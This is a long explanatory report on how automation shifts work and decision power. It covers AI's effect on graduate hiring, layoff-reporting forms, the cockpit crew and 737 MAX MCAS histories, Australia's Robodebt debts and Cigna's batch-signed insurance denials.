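Two papers from September 2026 seem to contradict each other about recent graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment of new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after adding people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed.

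Part of the difference is that Fairlie and Wu looked mainly at all recent graduates, so losses in a few subjects could disappear in the average. They also counted people without work, which leaves out a computing graduate who takes a lower-paid job in a shop. That loss would appear only in earnings data. The choice of exposure score adds uncertainty. Lund and colleagues describe an index by Dominski and Lee, updated for newer AI, on which a 10-point rise in an occupation's exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. That is far larger than most of the other estimates and, given Yin and colleagues' results, needs checking with other scores.

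AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some exposed occupations, without yet causing large job losses overall. In Massenkoff and McCrory's data, the hiring gap opened in 2024, and researchers with access to payroll records reported a decline in 2025. That is quick compared with the decades it took to explain what had happened to accounting and inventory clerks. Researchers outside the companies were best placed to notice the change, because existing staff saw nobody dismissed and applicants couldn't see the posts that employers had decided not to advertise.

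### The box that nobody ticked

New York's version of the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires companies to warn the state before a large layoff. Since March 2025, the form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff, and companies that tick it must name the technology. The National Law Review reported that more than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation.

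The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 announced job cuts across the country for which employers cited AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 a year earlier (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). These made up 21% of all cuts. But as of early December, no New York notice had cited AI.

Neither the zero from the New York notices nor the national figure of 142,393 is a reliable count of roles lost to AI. The two sources cover different companies, but if employers applied the same standard to both, at least a few New York notices should have the box ticked. A company may please investors by mentioning AI in an announcement, but ticking a box on a government form only invites questions. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to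 be a checkbox". The cause of job cuts is often unclear too, since a company may cut staff because sales are weak and then use AI to manage without them.

Even honest answers would miss gradual losses. In New York, a layoff counts as a mass layoff if, within 30 days, it affects at least 25 full-time employees who make up a third of the site's staff, or at least 250 employees (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025). Suppose an office of 1,000 people loses 10% of its staff each year to retirement and resignation, and AI lets it leave every post empty. After five years it has 410 fewer people, but it has laid no one off, so it never had to file a notice. A payroll count would show the fall but not the reason for it.

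Newer laws differ in how much of this they would record. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to say whether layoffs are connected to AI. California will require notice of AI-related layoffs from July 2027 and publish quarterly totals. Both depend on employers' explanations. New York's legislature has passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act, and in late August supporters were urging the governor to sign it. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would have to report each year how many people AI displaced, how many hours it cut and how many posts they chose not to refill because of it.

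The bill would also require employers to describe how people oversee their AI systems. But as in the benefits office, a manager's approval alone wouldn't show whether the manager or the AI had made the decision.

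## The airline cockpit: a removed crew member and an expanded automatic function

A law that requires employers to report eliminated jobs would not show when a machine gains power over people who keep their jobs. Both kinds of change have happened in the airline cockpit. Airlines eliminated the flight engineer's position after a long public fight. Decades later, Boeing gave software on its 737 MAX more power to move the aircraft's tail, and most pilots learned of the software only after it had contributed to a crash.

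### Two pilots or three

Flight engineers sat behind the two pilots and looked after the engines, fuel, electrics and hydraulics. From 1948, American rules required one on every new airliner with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a workload test, so a manufacturer could leave out the flight engineer if it showed that two pilots could handle the work. The DC-9 and the Boeing 737 both passed in the 1960s. Unions still kept a third person in some cockpits, and United Airlines had to fly the 737 with a cockpit crew of three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

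The dispute reached a crisis over the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9 that the FAA approved for two pilots in 1980. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a large union, objected that the FAA had not tested the workload properly. The government agreed to an inquiry in a deal that averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a former head of the FAA, a NASA aircraft operations chief and an Air Force general, and gave them 120 days to judge the DC-9-80 and the larger jets then in development, including the Boeing 757 and 767.

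For the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) held ten days of public hearings, watched crews at work on dozens of flights, and had independent experts reanalyse the safety record. Investigators had named the crew as a cause or factor in 74 of 230 accidents from 1971 to 1980. Two-person crews had 1.46 of these accidents per million departures, and three-person crews had 1.73. Per million hours in the air, two-person crews had the higher rate, at 1.58 compared with 0.96.

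Whether two-person or three-person crews had the lower accident rate depended on whether accidents were counted per departure or per flight hour, because three-person crews flew longer flights, about 1.8 hours on average against 0.9. The task force preferred to count departures, since most accidents happen near airports, but the difference was not statistically significant on either measure. Three-person crews also reported more near-collisions per departure, while two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude more often.

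The task force concluded that two-person crews were at least as safe as three-person crews and that safety did not justify a third seat. The first conclusion was a little stronger than 74 accidents could support, because a moderate difference in either direction could have gone undetected. But the record also gave little support to the unions' claim that a third person made flying safer. *Aviation's Safeguard*, by the pilots' union ALPA, states that rigorous testing had shown two-person crews to be safe. Two pilots became the standard as airlines retired their older jets.

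McLucas and colleagues also examined small changes in automation. The FAA had credited ten changes on the DC-9-80 with reducing workload. Nine removed something pilots used to do, and the tenth combined the autopilot, automatic throttle and related systems in one digital system. The task force concluded that automation had changed "the number, but not the nature" of the pilots' tasks. The manufacturer conceded that its main method of measuring workload, which timed visible actions, left out mental work. The task force accepted the method because nobody had a validated alternative. But it expected the pilot's role to change significantly over the next 20 years, and it advised the FAA to hire software experts and develop procedures for monitoring software changes.

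A count of roles would have shown the cockpit crew shrinking from three to two. Counting tasks would have shown that some of the flight engineer's work passed to machines and the rest to the pilots, while the captain kept the final decision. Unions, airlines and regulators had been arguing about the change since the 1940s, so nobody had to discover it afterwards.

### One pilot awake

Manufacturers have since proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise on long flights while the other flies alone. Airlines could then carry fewer pilots on routes that now need a relief crew. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the proposal, including two simulator experiments. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concludes that nobody can currently demonstrate that this arrangement would be as safe as having two pilots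 at the controls.

One problem is noticing that the lone pilot has fallen ill. In a simulation, a colleague took about 90 seconds on average to notice, and Rutten and colleagues found no sensor that could match a colleague's accuracy. Another problem is that the second pilot, once woken, may have impaired thinking for up to 35 minutes. The experiments used solo periods of 150 minutes, but healthy pilots need the toilet a little more than every two hours on average.

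The lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In one scenario, a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned. The researchers did not have full details of the systems that manufacturers planned to offer, so their conclusion is about what anyone could show in 2025, and better equipment could change it.

EASA says it needs more research and new technology before it can recommend going ahead, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, has since cited the findings at the UN's civil aviation body and argued that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot. The proposal would keep two pilots on the aircraft and change only part of the flight, but it still received years of scrutiny, largely because the rules specify how many pilots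 a large airliner must have.

### What Boeing's software did

In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It decided to fit larger engines to the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines had to sit further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. In some manoeuvres the controls felt lighter than the rules allowed. Boeing's answer was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which worked as follows:

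1. A sensor on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, roughly the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.
2. If the angle seemed too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, a computer tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could move the stabiliser back with switches on the control wheel.
4. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. It could repeat this many times.
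5. Two cut-out switches beside the pilots stopped it by removing power from the stabiliser's motor.

Boeing first designed MCAS for fast, tight turns that airline pilots would almost never make. Test flights then showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version.

| | First design | From March 2016 |
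|---|---|---|
| When it could act | High speed | High and low speed |
| What triggered it | High angle of attack and strong g-forces | High angle of attack |
| Largest tail movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

In the first design, a faulty angle sensor could not trigger MCAS in level flight because the g-forces would be too weak. After the redesign, one faulty sensor could trigger it. The tail could move a little under five degrees nose-down, and two full activations could take it to about that limit if the pilots did not reverse them. The first design would have needed eight activations, at 0.6 degrees each.

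### Who knew about it

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report quotes internal documents at length, and an international review reached similar conclusions about how information failed to reach the regulator.

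In 2013, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to call it MCAS internally and describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function that also moved the tail. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA accepted the plan. Boeing told the committee that it had never hidden MCAS and had repeatedly described it to regulators as new.

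The same committee found that on 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the stronger version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing told the FAA that the function operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which described the first design much better than the new one. The FAA agreed to the removal. Pilots moving from the previous 737 then took a short computer course that didn't mention MCAS, with no simulator session.

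According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing did not send the FAA any certification documents describing the expansion. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training said they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, found that the information Boeing gave separate groups about MCAS was "so fragmented" that its implications were hard to recognise. The reviewers believed that if the FAA's technical staff had understood the whole function, they would probably have asked for a special analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface that pilots move with the control column.

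In its safety assessment, Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines about this. Its engineers raised concerns about the single sensor in 2015 and about repeated activation in 2016. They did not report these concerns to the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to do so.

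### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, identified the problem and told the crew to use the cut-out switches. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings, but not that the crew had used the switches.

The next day the same aircraft took off with a different crew and nobody to give that advice. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346.

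The rescue on the first Lion Air flight shows that a person with no controls to handle can sometimes see a problem that two busy pilots miss. It doesn't prove that the unions were right about the third seat. McLucas and colleagues found accidents to which a third crew member had contributed as well as cases in which one had helped, and one rescue can't outweigh that wider record. A manual that explained MCAS might have helped both crews more.

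Boeing's first bulletin after the Lion Air crash told pilots how to deal with an unwanted nose-down movement but did not name MCAS, and the FAA's emergency order the next day did not name it either. Boeing named it in a message to airlines on 10 November, 12 days after the crash and more than two and a half years after the redesign.

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares two angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot move the tail further than pilots can counter with the control column. MAX pilots must train in a simulator. The international review had made 12 recommendations, including more attention to how pilots handle automation, according to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019).

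In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also gives the FAA more control over company employees who do certification work on the agency's behalf. The disclosure rule depends on what a system can do by itself, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by calling the system an addition to an old one.

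### Did the change escape because it was small?

A presidential inquiry examined the removal of the flight engineer before most of the new jets had flown, but the public learned about the more powerful MCAS software only after a crash. Unions could fight over the engineer's seat because anyone could see whether it was filled, and engineers stood to lose their jobs if it was removed. No pilot lost a job because of MCAS, and ALPA could hardly object to a function that the manual didn't mention.

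Commercial pressure explains part of the difference. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch to the MAX cheaply, with little retraining, and it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. But manufacturers and airlines also had plenty to gain from removing the third seat in 1981, when the unions had both a motive to resist and enough information to do so.

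Delegated certification also matters, because the FAA relies on Boeing employees to check much of Boeing's work. The international review found that these employees faced "undue pressures" and that the FAA was too little involved to judge MCAS properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The FAA could also fail when its own staff had seen a danger. At least 18 of its officials, including 13 technical experts, objected that fragments from an exploding engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable, but senior managers approved the design, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports. This risk had nothing to do with automation, and nobody had introduced it in small steps.

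Regulators have also examined small changes to automation. An earlier DC-9 had 34 cockpit changes but kept a crew of two. The FAA judged that eight of the changes reduced workload and the rest made no difference, then spent six days testing the whole cockpit on a simulated airline route. It did this without a strike threat or a presidential inquiry. The tests measured workload, so they would not necessarily have exposed a dangerous sensor failure.

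The size of a change probably matters most when it determines how much scrutiny the change gets. A manufacturer then has a reason to make each change look small, as Boeing's 2013 plan did. The increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees was more than fourfold, but the people who most needed to know about it either never received the figure or saw it as a detail of a familiar system.

None of the usual counts would have given a warning. The MAX had two pilots before and after the redesign, and their list of tasks stayed the same. A count of decisions would have barely changed, because MCAS hardly ever acted in normal flight. But the limit on how far the software could move the tail did change before the crashes. Anyone monitoring automation should therefore record what a system is allowed to do as well as what it usually does, and reopen the safety assessment when that limit rises.

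### Practice at taking over

Boeing's assumption about quick reactions raises a more general problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring a machine may no longer be good at doing its work. Operators are also most likely to have to take over when something unusual has happened and the work is harder than normal.

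Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people struggle to monitor a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Someone who takes over also needs time to understand the current situation, as Rutten and colleagues saw when resting pilots returned to the controls. Bainbridge's operator might want to intervene but no longer be able to, which is a different problem from a reviewer deferring to a machine out of habit. Bainbridge also noted that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

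For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

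The experiment tested only sixteen pilots and did not follow them over time, so it can't show how quickly skills fade. It does suggest that a test of manual landings could miss the skills most at risk. The crews on the two MAX flights had to recognise a false sensor reading among several alarms, which is closer to what Casner's pilots found hard.

Lost practice is still unlikely to be the main explanation for the crashes. Boeing's test pilot, who flew for a living, also reacted too slowly, and the Lion Air crew had never heard of MCAS. The Ethiopian crew used the cut-out switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that moves the tail. Practice would have helped them most if they had rehearsed this failure in a simulator, with realistic forces on the wheel.

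## Australia's Robodebt: removing human review from benefit debts

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme to find overpaid benefits, which became known as Robodebt. The department removed most of the staff work that used to catch false debts, whereas the two trained pilots on a 737 MAX could at least try to correct software that was acting on a false reading. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal".

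### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

Australian law bases income support on a person's earnings each fortnight, so that help arrives when earnings are low. Recipients report those earnings themselves. From 2004 the department compared their reports with what employers had told the tax office and found about 300,000 mismatches a year.

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) explains that staff had the resources to investigate only about 20,000 income discrepancies. Richard Glenn was then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies. Under the old process, an officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide pay records. Officers could spread a year's income evenly across its fortnights only after trying "every possible means" of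 finding the real figures.

The 2015 budget included a plan to review 866,857 old mismatches and recover more than A$1 billion. To reach those numbers, the department removed the officers' work in two steps. The figures below come from Glenn and from the Royal Commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces.

| | Before July 2015 | From July 2015 | From September 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
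| Scale | About 20,000 reviews a year | 100,000 reviews | 20,000 letters a week |
| Who had to find the pay records | The recipient, then the department | The recipient | The recipient |
| If no records arrived | An officer averaged annual income as a last resort | An officer averaged annual income | Software averaged annual income |

The weekly letters gave recipients 21 days to go online and confirm or correct the tax office's income figure. If someone ignored the letter and a reminder, the software averaged the income, calculated any debt and sent a debt notice. Glenn reports that 126,571 people received debt notices from the online system in 2016. They were only 8% of the people who received debt notices from the department that year, so the new method would have been hard to detect from the department's overall total.

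The burden of proof had moved to recipients, who might have to find payslips from five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, and some of their employers had since closed. The system's designers also left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online.

In a 2015 pilot, only about 40% of people contacted the department after the first letter, so it could have expected averaging to decide most cases. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of everyone who had gone through the online process.

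### How averaging created a debt

Suppose a woman earns $26,000 between July and December, or $2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. From January to June she receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight and correctly reports that she has no earnings. Under simplified rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar a recipient earns above $150 a fortnight.

Her employer told the tax office only that she earned $26,000 in the financial year, which runs from July to June in Australia. The software divides that by 26 and uses the result, $1,000, as her income for every fortnight.

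| Each fortnight from January to June | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | $500 | $75 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights the false overpayment comes to $5,525. The department often added a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to $6,077.50. If her employer had given the exact dates, the software would have put all her income in the first half of the year and found no debt. But employers only had to report which financial year the income was from.

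Averaging is most misleading for people with irregular work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Glenn found that averaging sometimes worked in a recipient's favour, but he also described a woman who received a bill for $4,386. A debt collector demanded immediate payment, and an officer later reassessed her case by hand and cut the debt to $508.

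### Why the warnings failed

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with a law based on actual fortnightly earnings. A paper to ministers in February 2015 therefore said that the plan would need new legislation. On 20 February, Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, approved further work on the plan.

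Within eleven days, a draft for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior Human Services official had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services during the drafting. A Cabinet committee approved the plan in March from a document that left out the warning. New legislation would have had to retrospectively change how much support people had been entitled to, and the Royal Commission thought Parliament and the public would have opposed it.

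Recipients and journalists noticed the false debts within about three months of the full launch. By December 2016 the media were reporting them widely, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, had written to the minister explaining what was wrong with averaging. Ministers insisted that the system had not changed and that they were recovering taxpayers' money. The department paused the online system in January 2017 and improved its letters and screens, but it continued to use averaging.

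Glenn's April 2017 report ended up protecting the scheme. It criticised the letters, the website and the lack of help for recipients, but called the debts "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department. This was a poor test of accuracy, because the department had stopped collecting the information that could show a debt was false.

Officials had also misled the Ombudsman's office. Social Services first gave it a new legal opinion that supported averaging without citing any legislation or case law. When the office pressed for earlier advice, officials supplied the 2014 opinion and falsely claimed that the plan had changed since. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one of them had done this intentionally. Glenn decided not to question in his report whether averaging was lawful, and ministers then cited the report as proof that it was.

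The Ombudsman's office raised the question of legality again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded it to leave this out of a follow-up report. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) instead announced "significant progress" on the earlier recommendations.

Meanwhile, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal kept ruling that averaging alone could not prove a debt. In an interview with the University of Sydney (2023), the legal scholar Terry Carney, a former tribunal member, said there were 220 such rulings. The department corrected each case but went on averaging other people's income. According to Carney, the government never appealed because an appeal would have made the rulings public. In August 2018, a law firm told Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. Social Services neither asked for a final version nor acted on the draft.

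Two recipients took the question to the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services recalculated the first recipient's debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. But at its lawyers' suggestion, it sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. He said in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings. On 19 November the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. Soon afterwards, the court ended the second case by declaring that such debts had no adequate basis.

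Stopping the scheme therefore took about three years from the public outcry and five from the first legal advice. The Ombudsman had relied on the department for information. The department could limit the effect of each tribunal ruling to one person, but it could not do this with a public judgment of the Federal Court.

The government later cancelled debts totalling $1.751 billion and repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people. It settled a class action in 2020, and a court approved a second settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. About 125,000 people are due compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that Parliament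 passed a law in September exempting the new payments from benefit income tests.

### How discretion moved to the designers

Officers had lost little more than one task, finding out what a person had actually earned, so a task count would have made the change look minor. A count of roles would have wrongly suggested that human decision-making had grown, because so many people needed help with the online system that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff.

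A count of decisions made without an officer would have shown a steep rise from September 2016, but nothing in the year before. Officers were still calculating the debts that year, so all 100,000 reviews would have counted as human decisions, even though nobody was asking employers for the real figures any more. Large numbers of complaints began reaching the Ombudsman only at the end of 2016. This fits the idea that smaller steps attract less attention, but the first year also had fewer cases, and people who responded could talk to an officer.

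Two Dutch scholars, Bovens and Zouridis, described a similar change long before Robodebt in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). In their account, officials who deal directly with the public have some discretion in applying the rules to each case. When software applies the rules instead, that discretion passes to the people who design it. They must decide what a vague term means, which records to use and which exceptions to allow, and each choice affects every case.

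Their main example is the Dutch student grants office. Its officials once knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They could also be arbitrary. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. The office gave a girl less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Each automated step required the office to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision, although they were still formally responsible. A 1986 law replaced these officials with staff who entered data from forms, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected. Counting roles would date the change to 1986, some years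 after the officials had stopped making most of the decisions.

Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. After the law changed that year, cameras recorded the number plate and a central computer issued a fixed fine. Drivers no longer got a reduction, even if they could prove that the sign was missing.

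Bovens and Zouridis thought software had some advantages over the old system, since it cannot detect who came by car. They cite research in which decisions were more often legally correct when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred when the software gave only partial support and officials relied on it too much. Their main worry was that nobody checked the designers' choices as closely as courts and managers had checked the officials'. In one case, an administrative court rejected the interpretation of the travel cost rules built into the student grants software.

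They called the change in both agencies "insidious". Politicians had approved the new laws and the spending on computers but had never openly debated whether they wanted software to replace officials' judgement. Robodebt's designers had the same kind of power. For example, their decision to trust the dates employers gave could create a false debt for anyone whose employer had simply entered the whole year. But the Dutch parliament had changed the law to allow automatic decisions, while Australian officials avoided asking for a new law.

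### Was the software to blame?

Averaging needs nothing more advanced than division, so Robodebt can look like a political and legal failure in which the computer was incidental. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, researcher Nataliya Ilyushina argues that "it is not the machine that failed" but people's judgement about what it could do. There is good evidence for this view. Ministers wanted savings, officials hid legal advice, and officers who calculated debts by hand in 2015 used the same unlawful method. The department could also have kept using software only to find mismatches, as it had since 2004.

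But the scale did depend on automation. Reviews first rose from 20,000 to 100,000 a year, mainly because officers no longer had to investigate, though they still did the calculations. The department then planned 783,000 for 2016–17, which would have been very hard without software. Under the old process, the cost of an officer's time had discouraged the department from pursuing weak cases. According to Information Age, the Royal Commission called the removal of human intervention "a key factor" in what went wrong.

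Changing the law would not have solved the whole problem either. If Parliament had authorised averaging, the woman in the example would have received the same bill for $6,077.50 and would have had to pay it. Politics and weak legal controls best explain why the department adopted an unlawful method and kept it for so long, and automation let the department apply it to so many people within months.

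### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Agencies would have to explain in plain language how they use automation, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the rules in the software. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Bovens and Zouridis had proposed similar measures in 2002, including public access to the software's decision rules and a special authority to supervise it. If outside experts had been able to read Robodebt's rules in 2016, they could have found the flaw in averaging without waiting for false debts to reveal it.

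In November 2023 the government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government promised to consider a legal framework for automation and a body to audit it. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies deal with the Ombudsman. Those recommendations address the two points at which officials had concealed the legal problem.

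Reform of automated decision-making has been slower. A Privacy Act amendment passed in late 2024 requires organisations, from December 2026, to disclose in their privacy policies when computer programs make decisions that could significantly affect people. But an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) argued in April that "nothing has changed" on the legal framework or the audit body. A future framework's definition of an automated decision will also matter, because a definition limited to decisions with no human involvement would have missed Robodebt's first 100,000 reviews.

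Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* concludes that the reforms as a whole protect individual rights better than before but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes. Newer assessment systems may be an example. According to the New Daily piece, a tribunal reviewing one of their decisions can only order another assessment, after which the software decides again. If so, someone could win an appeal without a person ever deciding their case.

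## Insurance denials and credit scores: when a human approval is not a decision

Robodebt's designers took officers out of most cases. The American health insurer Cigna still had doctors sign its denials, but they did so without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on in 2023, the doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which works out to about 100 hours in total.

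### How Cigna's system worked

Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former paediatrician hired to find savings, and his team listed tests and treatments with the illnesses that justified each one. Software compared the codes on each bill with the list, and Cigna paid if they matched. If they didn't, the software sent the claim to a medical director, a staff doctor who reviews claims. The doctor rejected these claims in batches with an electronic signature. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

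Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. The medical director who signed his letter rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

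Former executives said that rejecting a claim after the usual review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, so for cheap procedures it cost Cigna less to pay the bill. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying without review, and to save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A proper review would have cost more than that, so the saving depended on the doctors not doing one.

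PxDx therefore didn't take much work away from doctors, because nobody had been reviewing many of these claims before. A role count would have shown the medical directors still in their posts, and a task count would have shown one extra task, signing. The medical judgement was in the list that Muney's team had written, but a count of denials by doctors would have risen, which would have looked like more human decision-making. Bovens and Zouridis similarly found that discretion had moved to the designers of Dutch government software.

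### Cigna's reply

Cigna says it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures, after the patient has had the treatment, and that it pays 94% of the claims automatically. A doctor whose claim fails can appeal or resubmit it with a different diagnosis code. Patients who use a provider in Cigna's network should not receive a bill for a refused claim. The company also says PxDx is simple sorting technology that "does not involve algorithms, artificial intelligence, or machine learning".

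This correction is partly fair. Refusing to pay for a vitamin test is less serious than refusing to pay for an operation, and matching codes is a sensible way to approve routine claims. If the 94% approval rate also held in early 2022, the 300,000 denials came from about 5 million claims, and software approved the other 4.7 million without a doctor. Few people would object to that, since an automatic approval doesn't harm the patient.

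But the reply doesn't address the complaint about the signature, which holds whether or not the software counts as AI. Cigna says its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, and a person can't review much in 1.2 seconds.

### "Pushes the button"

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Under their insurance plans, a medical director was supposed to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had met this requirement, because the patients themselves said that doctors were using the system.

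The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge found that Cigna's reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plan's plain language. The judge added that, under the patients' allegations, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. The court has to assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so the order settles what the promise meant but makes no finding about what Cigna did.

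The case is moving slowly. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed in August, names two remaining plaintiffs and refers to a parallel case in Connecticut. By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the patients can sue as a class, and the court had set the trial for November 2027.

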